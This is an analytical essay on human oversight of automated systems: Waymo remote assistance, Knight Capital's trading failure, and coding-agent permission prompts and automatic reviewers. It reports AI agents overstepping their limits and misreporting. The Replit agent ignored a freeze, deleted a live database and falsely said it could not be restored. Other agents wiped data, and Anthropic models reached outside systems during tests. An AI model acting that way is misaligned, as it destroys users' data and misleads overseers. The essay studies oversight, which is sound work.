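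The real figures must have been different. Only about 800 cars were in the zone all day, so 1,200 cannot have been waiting at once. Spread evenly over eleven hours, 7,000 crossings come to only eleven a minute, which 70 people answering two requests a minute each could easily handle. Either the requests arrived in a sharp peak, as Waymo says, or each took much longer than half a minute, or far fewer than 70 people were available to answer them. The figure of 70 dates from the following February and covers every city Waymo serves. Waymo has not released the data that would show which explanation is right.

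A sharp peak is quite plausible, because the requests had a common cause. Suppose that on an ordinary day each of 3,000 cars asks one question an hour, about things like a badly parked lorry or a strange set of cones. That makes 50 requests a minute. Since the reasons are unrelated, busy and quiet cars largely cancel out, and the total seldom rises above 70. An operator could conclude that 35 assistants were plenty. Then the power fails, and 800 cars meet the same problem within minutes of each other. If each asks once every four minutes, those cars alone make 200 requests a minute, a peak the operator could not have predicted from records of ordinary days.

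This applies to any group of machines that share a reviewer. If a company's software agents all ask for approval when they hit a database error, they will all ask at once when the database fails, which is also when the reviewer is busiest. In the simple model of when asking is worthwhile, each question imposed a fixed burden, but here the burden of one car's question depends on how many other cars are asking.

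The order in which people answer the cars' requests matters too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed from pictures of the blackout that some Waymos were blocking others. Clearing the third car in a line is wasted effort if the first is still waiting. Smith has observed that the industry generally handles a surplus of requests badly, and he suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning them could make delays much longer than a staff shortage would. He was writing just after the blackout and called this speculation. It fits Waymo's later mention of a backlog and its statement at the hearing that it had since created a triage system for operational problems.

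### When stopping is not safe

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, the car drives but may call on a person to take over. At level 4, which Waymo claims, the car needs no such person within its service area because it can always bring itself to a safe condition. Smith questions whether a car that waits for remote help always qualifies as level 4. He accepts that label if the car keeps moving safely or parks out of the way, but thinks level 3 is arguably the right one if the car "would simply pause in an active lane of traffic" where a human driver would not. For four years he has pressed for the standard that defines these levels to set minimum requirements for a safe stop.

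The label affects how many assistants the owner needs. If a car is level 4, its owner can treat assistants as a convenience and have only a few. But if the car waits in a live lane until somebody answers, the assistants are part of what makes it safe, and the owner needs enough of them for the evening when the most cars need help.

One car waiting for an answer on a quiet street does almost no harm, since it hits nobody and other drivers can go round it. Waiting becomes harmful when hundreds of cars do it in the same part of the city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of frozen robotaxis blocking the roads during an earthquake, flood or fire.

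### Fewer questions or more people

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars ask humans for help less often. It now tells the fleet when a region has lost power, so that the cars can cross dark junctions "more decisively". In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), Jain says that in such an outage "they don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This replaces occasional human approval with unsupervised action, but only at dark junctions during a power outage. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance in Mass Transit's *CA* and favoured giving the cars more power to act.

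This approach has clear benefits. In the illustration, cutting requests by 30% would prevent the backlog entirely, whereas Waymo would need 30 more assistants on duty to achieve the same by hiring. The update also helps a car that cannot reach anyone. The San Francisco blackout knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, and assistants cannot help a car without a connection, however many are on duty.

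What Waymo gave up is harder to judge, because it has not published how often an assistant told a car to wait at a dark signal when the car would otherwise have gone. Waymo may have given up almost nothing, since the cars were built to treat these signals as four-way stops, and they brake for cyclists and pedestrians whether or not anyone is advising them. Waymo says assistants have no role in avoiding collisions from moment to moment.

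But a person can notice other things at a dark junction, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, as officers did that night. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The article doesn't link that recall to the blackout update, and there may be no link. But the recall does show that the cars still had trouble reading officers' gestures eleven months after the blackout, and cars should probably keep asking a person about them.

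Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the March hearing, argued that Waymo must hire more staff and be able to call on many more in an emergency. He also asked how the company could justify relying on workers in the Philippines to assess a junction in San Francisco. Jain replied that their location had made no difference and that Waymo can add assistants as demand rises. The second claim is hard to reconcile with what happened on 20 December. Waymo's representatives said they had since improved staffing for large incidents, but gave no numbers.

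Staffing for the peak is expensive. On the invented figures above, an ordinary day requires 25 assistants and a blackout requires 100, so 75 of the 100 would usually have nothing to do. The Patriot crews showed how poorly people stay alert when they are idle. An on-call reserve would cost less, but assembling it might take longer than the twenty minutes in which the backlog forms.

Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, described another approach in its own letter to Markey. It tracks how busy its assistants are, and when they have too much to do it can call in more staff, move work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. If the company fixes the threshold beforehand, this last step limits the fleet to a size the assistants can support. Waymo's suspension of service had the same effect but came late, when each car still had to get home through the dark junctions.

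Officials also asked for faster contact, which California had already passed a law to require. AB 1777, passed in 2024, gave robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a telephone line on which first responders reach a person within 30 seconds. Mahmood called the gap between 30 seconds and the 50 minutes he had heard about "massive". The rule covers calls from firefighters and police, and sets no limit on how long a car may wait for an assistant. A faster line would have spared the dispatcher the long hold but might not have got the car moved. Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, said that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled vehicle even after his crews get through.

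The fire and emergency departments also asked that Waymo's software receive the notices they already issue telling drivers to avoid an area, and keep the cars out without anyone having to respond. Waymo would not commit to this at the hearing. During the blackout, a Waymo had driven into a marked fire scene, and a firefighter had to leave other work to deal with it.

### The school bus in Austin

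On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals and to stay stopped. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what happened next. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not make rules.

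A Waymo with nobody in it, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went by. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

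The car had behaved better than the people around it until it got the answer. It had stopped, flagged its uncertainty, and sent a sensible question. If the assistants had been as overloaded as they were in San Francisco, the car might well have stayed stopped until the bus retracted its arms, which would have been the right result.

The NTSB has not yet published a probable cause or explained why the assistant said no. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises two possible reasons, that the assistant may not have held a US driving licence and that a slow connection may have delivered an outdated picture. Neither looks likely to explain much. The assistant was in Michigan, and the assistants without US licences whom the report complains about work overseas. The typical delay between a Waymo and its American centres is about 150 milliseconds each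 way, while a bus takes many seconds to load. Time pressure is at least as plausible an explanation. Waymo told Markey that it measures assistants on correctness and handling time, and a person who knows they are being timed may look less carefully than they should.

The assistant in Novi was asked about a fact, and the car treated the answer as permission. Somebody asked "is this a school bus with active signals?" thinks about what is in the picture, while "may I drive past this bus while children are boarding?" would make them think about what happens if they are wrong. In 2003 a Patriot commander ordered launchers to be made ready without realising that the order would fire one. The question in Novi did not say what a "No" would do, and it is not known whether the assistant understood this.

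All seven companies that Markey questioned told him that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The Austin case casts doubt on this, as he argues in his report, and the problem is not limited to one faulty car. This safeguard works best when the car's own evidence is clear, which is when it least needs advice. A car can reject a path that runs into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. The Austin car requested help with the bus because its evidence was inconclusive, so it had little basis for rejecting the wrong answer.

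A second assistant could have checked the first. If each makes this mistake one time in a hundred, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will make it only once in ten thousand. But their mistakes may be related. If glare on the camera hid the lights from one assistant, it would also hide them from the other. Assigning two people to each question would also halve the number of questions the pool can answer, so Waymo could use a second assistant only for the few where a wrong answer might kill someone.

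A fixed rule would have fewer drawbacks. Once the car has detected a school bus with its stop arm out, it could stay put until the arm goes in, whatever an assistant tells it. Sometimes it would wait behind a bus with a broken arm, and then a person could take a second look. The delay would do little harm, because the law requires everyone to wait anyway. At a dark junction, though, waiting can hold up an ambulance. Waymo therefore has good reason to let its cars act more freely at dark junctions than around school buses, since one level of caution for the whole fleet wouldn't suit both.

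### Before and after the wrong answer

Other Waymos had passed school buses before the Austin car did, some because of an entirely different fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo had designed its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do. In some cars that had stopped for a school bus, the software then determined that the car was obstructing the bus, and the car drove on.

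Waymo replaced the software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The software had made those errors on its own. In January, the car correctly stopped and requested an answer from a person, but the person gave the wrong one, so neither correcting the software nor having a human answer removed the problem.

The regulator also has doubts about the fix. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that it opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymos on 9 November 2026 because most of the school bus incidents had happened after the company reported the fix complete. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. In one, a car stopped briefly and then went ahead while a pupil was crossing the street. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo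 pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's response that it had received no school bus citation since March 2026. If so, something Waymo did after January may have worked, though summer holidays account for part of that period. There is no public count of how many of the 25 incidents involved an assistant's answer.

Human drivers are a poor standard for judging Waymo because they often pass school buses illegally too. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were not Waymos, and School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a survey that estimated about 39.3 million illegal passes in the US in a year. But unlike one driver's mistake, a fault in Waymo's software, or in how the company words a question, can be repeated in every car it owns.

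### Few rules for the people who answer

Markey's investigation, published in March 2026, found no federal standards for remote assistance. Companies decide for themselves how many assistants to employ, where they work, what licence they hold and how much delay is acceptable. None of the seven companies would tell him how often its cars ask for help. Waymo argued that the figure is a trade secret and not material to the cars' performance, since the cars resolve most requests themselves.

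On 31 March Markey (2026) wrote to the head of NHTSA about the findings and called for federal oversight. He has also said he is working on legislation. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who co-wrote the drone experiments on approval and veto, had already told Reuters that the blackout showed the need to regulate how robotaxi operators use remote help, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

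Besides the 30-second telephone line, California requires training for remote assistants, which Zoox cites in its letter. San Francisco can't add its own rules, because the state controls the permits. In 2025 Waymo also had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its programme against a voluntary industry code. The auditors spent several days at an assistance centre and confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the code. The audit covered the assistants' training and day-to-day work, so it would not have shown what happens when a third of a city loses power.

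A rule on response times alone could make matters worse, because the quickest way for an assistant to meet a deadline is to look less carefully. Regulators would also need the assistants' error rate. Waymo could calculate it, because it logs every exchange between a car and an assistant, and its cameras record what happened next.

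## Knight Capital and agents that deleted data: damage done before anyone stopped it

Unlike Waymo's cars, which did harm by waiting too long for people, a trading program at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, acted without any human approval. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, it bought and sold far more shares than customers had ordered, while staff who could have disconnected it tried to work out what was wrong. Knight lost more than $460 million. More recently, AI agents have deleted companies' databases, in one case while the owner watched.

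### One server out of eight

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The main public account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

The program was a router that split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges until the customer had all the shares. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

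In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the technician's work, as no written procedure required it.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting started Power Peg, which kept sending orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this on to the router. From 212 small customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not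 own.

### Ninety-seven emails and a fix that spread the fault

Knight had a warning an hour and a half before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. They were the best chance to prevent the loss, because the faulty server had not yet sent any runaway orders. But even a careful reader might not have understood the error, since nobody had used Power Peg for nine years.

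When the market opened, Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that temporarily held trades the system could not match to an order. Because the account collected trades from several sources, they could not quickly tell where the trades came from. Their monitoring screen gave no alarms and did not show each account's limit, so the person watching had to know it already. It also lagged in heavy trading, so its figures were wrong that morning.

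The engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This left Power Peg there to respond to the reused setting, and those servers began sending runaway orders too. The fix was sensible on its face, because the trouble had started the day the new software went live and undoing the latest change is often the safest response when a system fails.

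Knight's staff could have stopped the fault without understanding it by disconnecting the router. But that would also have cut off genuine customers, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do it, so the engineers kept looking for the cause while the router stayed connected. The air traffic controllers in Dekker and Woods's study also had to choose between acting on thin evidence and waiting for better evidence. Waiting cost Knight an average of $10 million a minute, and a needless disconnection would probably have cost far less. An engineer who knew those figures would have disconnected the router on suspicion alone, but nobody had worked them out beforehand, and engineers could not get them from the screen.

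### Limits that stop an order before it leaves

Two years earlier, the SEC had described nearly the same accident in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). In its hypothetical example, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people take two minutes to notice, the program has already sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

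The rule therefore requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. A broker must set credit limits for its customers and a capital limit for the whole firm, and its systems must block any order that would exceed them. The systems must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders. The broker has to control these checks itself, with narrow exceptions, and review them at least once a year. Before the rule, some brokers let customers trade under the broker's name with no checks, a practice known as "naked" access.

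Most of this already applied to Knight in August 2012. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades were accumulating, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working $2 million limit would have stopped the router in about a second. A $100 million limit would have stopped it in about 40 seconds, and Knight would have lost about $7 million if losses grew in proportion to the positions.

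A limit can do this because it only compares two numbers. It blocks the order whether the cause is a missed server, a typing error or fraud, whereas Knight's staff felt they had to find the cause first. It also works just as fast on the busiest morning of the year. But it doesn't check whether an order is correct, so it will sometimes block a large order that a customer wants, and it will let through any mistake that is small enough.

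It also has to cover the right kind of mistake. Knight had a check that blocked orders priced too far from the market, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening, including the 212 that set off the fault. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

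A later trading error at Citigroup in London triggered both warnings and hard limits. On 2 May 2022 a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares typed the figure into the wrong box and created an order for $444 billion. *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes a pop-up with 711 warning messages, only the first 18 lines of which were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that the system allowed traders to override, then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up that showed the remaining total of about $196 billion.

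The warnings did not stop any of the orders, but hard limits blocked about $255 billion before trading began, and automatic controls suspended another $163 billion during trading. The trader cancelled the rest after 14 minutes, by which time Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The bank lost $48 million. The desk responsible for watching the orders did not escalate any of its 284 alerts, and a second monitoring team raised the problem by email about twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled.

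Citigroup's limits were still too loose. They allowed up to $2 billion for a single share and set no maximum for the whole basket, although the bank's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013. Doing a large action in small pieces lengthens the veto window. The trading program was due to spread the sales over the day, which is partly why cancelling after 14 minutes was still worthwhile.

### The Replit deletion

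On Replit, people describe the software they want and an AI agent writes it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software founders, was using it to build an app. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing. He had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", an instruction that SFist (2025) quotes from screenshots of the agent's messages.

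Lemkin's approval scheme existed only in his instructions to the agent. Replit had no means of enforcing either one, so the agent could act without approval. The app used one database for both testing and live data, and the agent had direct access to it. The agent deleted the contents without asking anyone. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

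Nobody has published how long the deletion took, but Lemkin discovered it only afterwards. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post in which he threatened "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his database since his last session. The agent then told him that it could not restore the data. That was false, and he had the data back by 19 July, about a day later. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent had either made the answer up or not known what recovery options existed. SaaStr's account says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which supports the second explanation. Lemkin could have lost recoverable data if he had believed the agent.

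Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund. He announced separate databases for testing and live use, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not change anything. Replit now documents the two databases as separate systems. This separation is a pre-set limit, because an agent that can reach only the test database cannot delete customers' data, however it interprets its instructions. Enforcing the freeze was harder. On 20 July the agent broke another freeze, seconds after Lemkin had posted that there was no way to enforce it.

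### A database deleted while its owner watched

Unlike Lemkin, Alexey Grigorev was at his computer when an agent deleted his data. On 26 February 2026, the agent erased two and a half years of students' work from the online courses he runs as DataTalks.Club. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* is his unusually frank account of it.

Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a new website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds and removes servers and databases and records what it has built. He put the new site in the same setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had advised him to keep them apart.

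Terraform's record of what it had already built was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without that record, Terraform treated everything as missing and started building it again. Grigorev noticed a suspiciously long list of new items and stopped the agent. This first veto worked, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile fetched the old record. He did not notice when the agent replaced the current record with the old one, which meant Terraform could now remove the real course platform too.

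The agent then wrote that it would delete the duplicates with a single Terraform command, because that would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this logical and let it run. By about 11 p.m. the command had removed the servers, the database and its automatic backups. Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for a typed "yes", but Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips that step. The list would have given him a chance to spot the live database.

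Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake only produced duplicates, which Grigorev caught. The deletion also required the swapped record and a proposal that sounded reasonable, much like the altered flight plans that pilots accepted in Olson and Sarter's simulator. Grigorev had the knowledge, authority and time to object, and would have done so if he had known the record had been swapped.

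Grigorev discovered the loss when he checked the course site and found it down. Amazon's support staff found a copy of the database that he could not see from his own account, and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. He no longer lets the agent run Terraform commands, and he now reviews each plan and runs it himself. He also switched on deletion protection, keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, and tests them by automatically restoring one every night.

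### Speed, recovery and discovery

| Case | How long the damage took | When someone noticed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | About 45 minutes | At the opening, but not the cause | Loss of more than $460 million |
| Citigroup, 2022 | 14 minutes | Within those 14 minutes | Loss of $48 million |
| Replit, 2025 | Not published | After the session | Data restored about a day later |
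| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | Less than an hour | Soon after the command finished | Data restored after 24 hours |

The fastest deletion did comparatively little lasting harm. In April 2026 an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, wiped the live database and its backups with one command. This took nine seconds, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but PocketOS eventually got all its data back. Nobody could have vetoed the deletion in nine seconds, and the company recovered because the agent could not reach one copy of the data. Knight had 45 minutes to step in, but it could not reverse its trades by restoring a backup, because other investors were on the other side of them.

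Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, already gave customers 48 hours to veto a deletion they had made on its website. But it carried out deletions immediately if a program requested them through its programming interface, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent used that interface, with a password-like token it had found on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions made through the interface.

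Two days is long enough to notice a missing database, because the website stops working and customers complain. Other damage can stay hidden for much longer. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on four incidents in which its models had got into real outside systems during security tests. One dated from January, and the company found it only in August. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the three incidents found earlier, and reports that neither of the two affected organisations the company had reached had noticed anything. The known cases of agents causing damage are therefore probably weighted towards damage that people notice.

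### How often it goes wrong

Unsupervised systems do most of their work without incident, which a list of disasters doesn't show. Knight's router normally handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares, far more orders than people could have approved one by one. There is no public count of how many databases AI agents work on without losing data.

Anthropic's search gives a rough idea of how often a different kind of failure happens. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents of similar severity besides those four, which involved seven test runs, or about one in 69 million. But most of those transcripts may have given the model no chance to reach an outside system. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which the model could have had internet access, and six of them were part of the incidents, or about one in 23,500. Neither figure is a rate for everyday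 use, because the models had been told to break into something and ran without their usual safeguards. The first search also missed an incident, so there may be others.

Low rates like these are a good argument against making a person approve every action, but a weaker one against pre-set limits, which add little burden on days when nothing goes wrong. The rates also don't show how bad the rare failure is. If Knight's router had earned the firm $100,000 more each trading day than a slower, supervised system, Knight would have needed about 18 years to earn back what it lost in 45 minutes. With a working limit of $100 million, it would have needed about 70 trading days.

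## Coding agents: permission prompts, interruptions and automatic review

Grigorev let his agent delete the servers because its proposal sounded reasonable. If an agent asks before every command, a programmer may face dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day, most of them about harmless commands. In 2026 Anthropic measured how well people make these decisions. It then changed Claude Code so that a second AI model makes most of them by default.

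### One command at a time

A coding agent works in a loop. The programmer types a task, such as "fix the failing login test", and the language model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The software around the model carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next action. Fixing one test might take thirty actions: searching the code, reading a few files, editing two, installing a missing package and running the tests several times.

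A permission prompt pauses the agent before an action runs. The programmer sees the command and answers yes or no, so this is an approval scheme with a separate request for each command. Claude Code originally asked before every file edit and every shell command (an instruction typed into the computer's terminal). Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that users therefore could not start a large task and walk away. Thirty answers at ten seconds each take only five minutes, but the programmer has to stay nearby the whole time. If they go to lunch after the third prompt, the agent waits at the fourth until they return.

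The prompt usually shows the command but not what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, identifies uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of them. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the script run whatever code it contains. The programmer would have to read the script to make an informed decision, and few people will do that after they have already answered many prompts.

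### Ways to ask less often

The simplest remedy is a list of commands that the agent may run without asking. A narrow entry, such as the command that runs the project's tests, does little harm. But an entry that allows anything beginning with "python" lets the agent run any program it can write in Python, including one that deletes files. Tools often offer to add an entry when the user approves a command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust in the agent.

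A sandbox limits what a command can reach once it runs. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands within limits on files and network access that the user controls. These pre-set limits can interfere with legitimate work, because many tasks need the network or files outside the sandbox. A sandbox with no network access would have saved Grigorev's database, but it would also have stopped the agent from moving his website to the cloud.

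The programmer can also turn the prompts off, watch the agent's output and interrupt when something looks wrong. This gives them a veto for as long as they keep watching. A second model can also review each command and block the ones that look dangerous. The commands it lets through run unsupervised unless the programmer is watching too.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn begins when Claude, the model inside Claude Code, starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or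 the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and may include several commands.

Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users check each action before it runs, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is a move from approval to a veto, because a command that would have waited for the user now runs unless the user stops it.

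Experienced users interrupt more often, but they may object about as often as before, because those who have turned off prompts can object only by interrupting. Users who still get prompts can object by refusing one. Anthropic later reported that users refuse 3% of prompts. If refusals were independent, about 9% of turns with three prompts would include at least one refusal. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's original settings pushed new users towards approval.

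People interrupt coding agents more often to correct or help them than to prevent danger. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude classified, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers, 57% of whom said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

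Dangerous commands are probably much rarer than misunderstandings, which would explain part of this difference. They also leave less time for a veto. An agent that has misunderstood the task may spend ten minutes writing the wrong code, and a programmer who checks the screen at any point can stop it with little lost. A deletion can finish before the programmer has read the command. Watching an agent is therefore a good way to correct misunderstandings, but it can't be relied on to prevent a dangerous command.

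Claude also stops by itself to ask questions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic considers these questions an important form of oversight, but acknowledges that some may be unnecessary or badly timed. The questions help only when the model recognises that it is unsure, so an agent that is confident but wrong about which database is the test copy will not ask.

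### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Turning off permission prompts matters less if people rarely use them to block dangerous actions. On 7 August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people block such actions when prompted.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers believed was a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did not run anything dangerous.

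The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it had allowed. These figures determine the rest of the table:

| | Automatic reviewer blocked | Automatic reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
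| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both a tester and the automatic reviewer, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. Adding the tester would thus have raised the catch rate by only about half a percentage point, while requiring a prompt for every command. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the automatic reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it missed, where a second opinion would have been most useful. A second reviewer adds little if both miss the same commands. Two Waymo assistants looking at the same blurred picture could likewise make the same mistake.

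The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer's catch rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, which Turan had to assume in the simulation. Part of the drop could instead come from testers who click quickly and carelessly, since they would reach 50 prompts sooner, and Anthropic does not report whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random.

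Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue was not the main problem. Shorter sessions or regular breaks could at best restore the catch rate to about 17%.

### Plans get more scrutiny than commands

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. In plan mode, Claude reads the code and writes a proposal, and it normally can't edit anything until the user approves. Instead of approving, the user can tell Claude to keep planning and say what to change.

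One likely reason for the difference is that a plan describes a goal, such as "Replace the login library and move existing users to the new one", and the programmer can tell whether it is the right one. A command such as "python3 setup.py" is one small step towards that goal and is hard to judge out of context. The programmer also reviews only one plan per task, but dozens of commands.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what people see when an agent asks for approval. Plans and diffs carry the most information; a diff shows the exact lines an edit would add or remove. Most prompts in working products show a one-line raw command, which carries the least. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other kinds of risky action without looking closely. These developers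 may simply be more careful, so the finding does not prove that the display caused the difference.

It makes sense to ask for approval mainly at the plan stage, but the two percentages don't show how often people catch dangerous actions. Most commands are harmless, so approving nearly all of them is correct. Many of the rejected plans were probably safe too, and were rejected because the user wanted a different design. To measure how well people review plans, researchers would have to plant a dangerous step in some of them, much as Olson and Sarter planted conflicts that pilots often missed.

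A plan also can't reveal a problem that arises only when the agent carries it out. Grigorev would probably have approved a plan to "remove the duplicate servers", because he wanted them removed. The danger came from a swapped file that no such plan would have mentioned. An agent therefore needs to ask again before the few actions that nobody can undo.

Irreversible actions may be rare enough for people to review them properly. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API appeared irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would send eight prompts per 1,000 actions. However, Claude made these estimates from limited context, and a live agent would have to recognise an irreversible action before taking it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, about 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production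 or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous.

### Average and careful reviewers

The catch rate in everyday work could be higher or lower than 13.6%. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. A programmer who knows which database holds the customers' records may notice a threat to it that a stranger would miss. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and Anthropic describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous.

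Anthropic meant to compare its automatic reviewer with "an average user clicking through prompts", not with a careful one. It still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when Claude makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems customers depend on). That advice is consistent with the experiment only if those people review differently from the testers. An engineer who knows the system, gets one request a day and has ten minutes to study it may well review differently. If a company just turns the prompts back on, its engineers will probably review much as the testers did.

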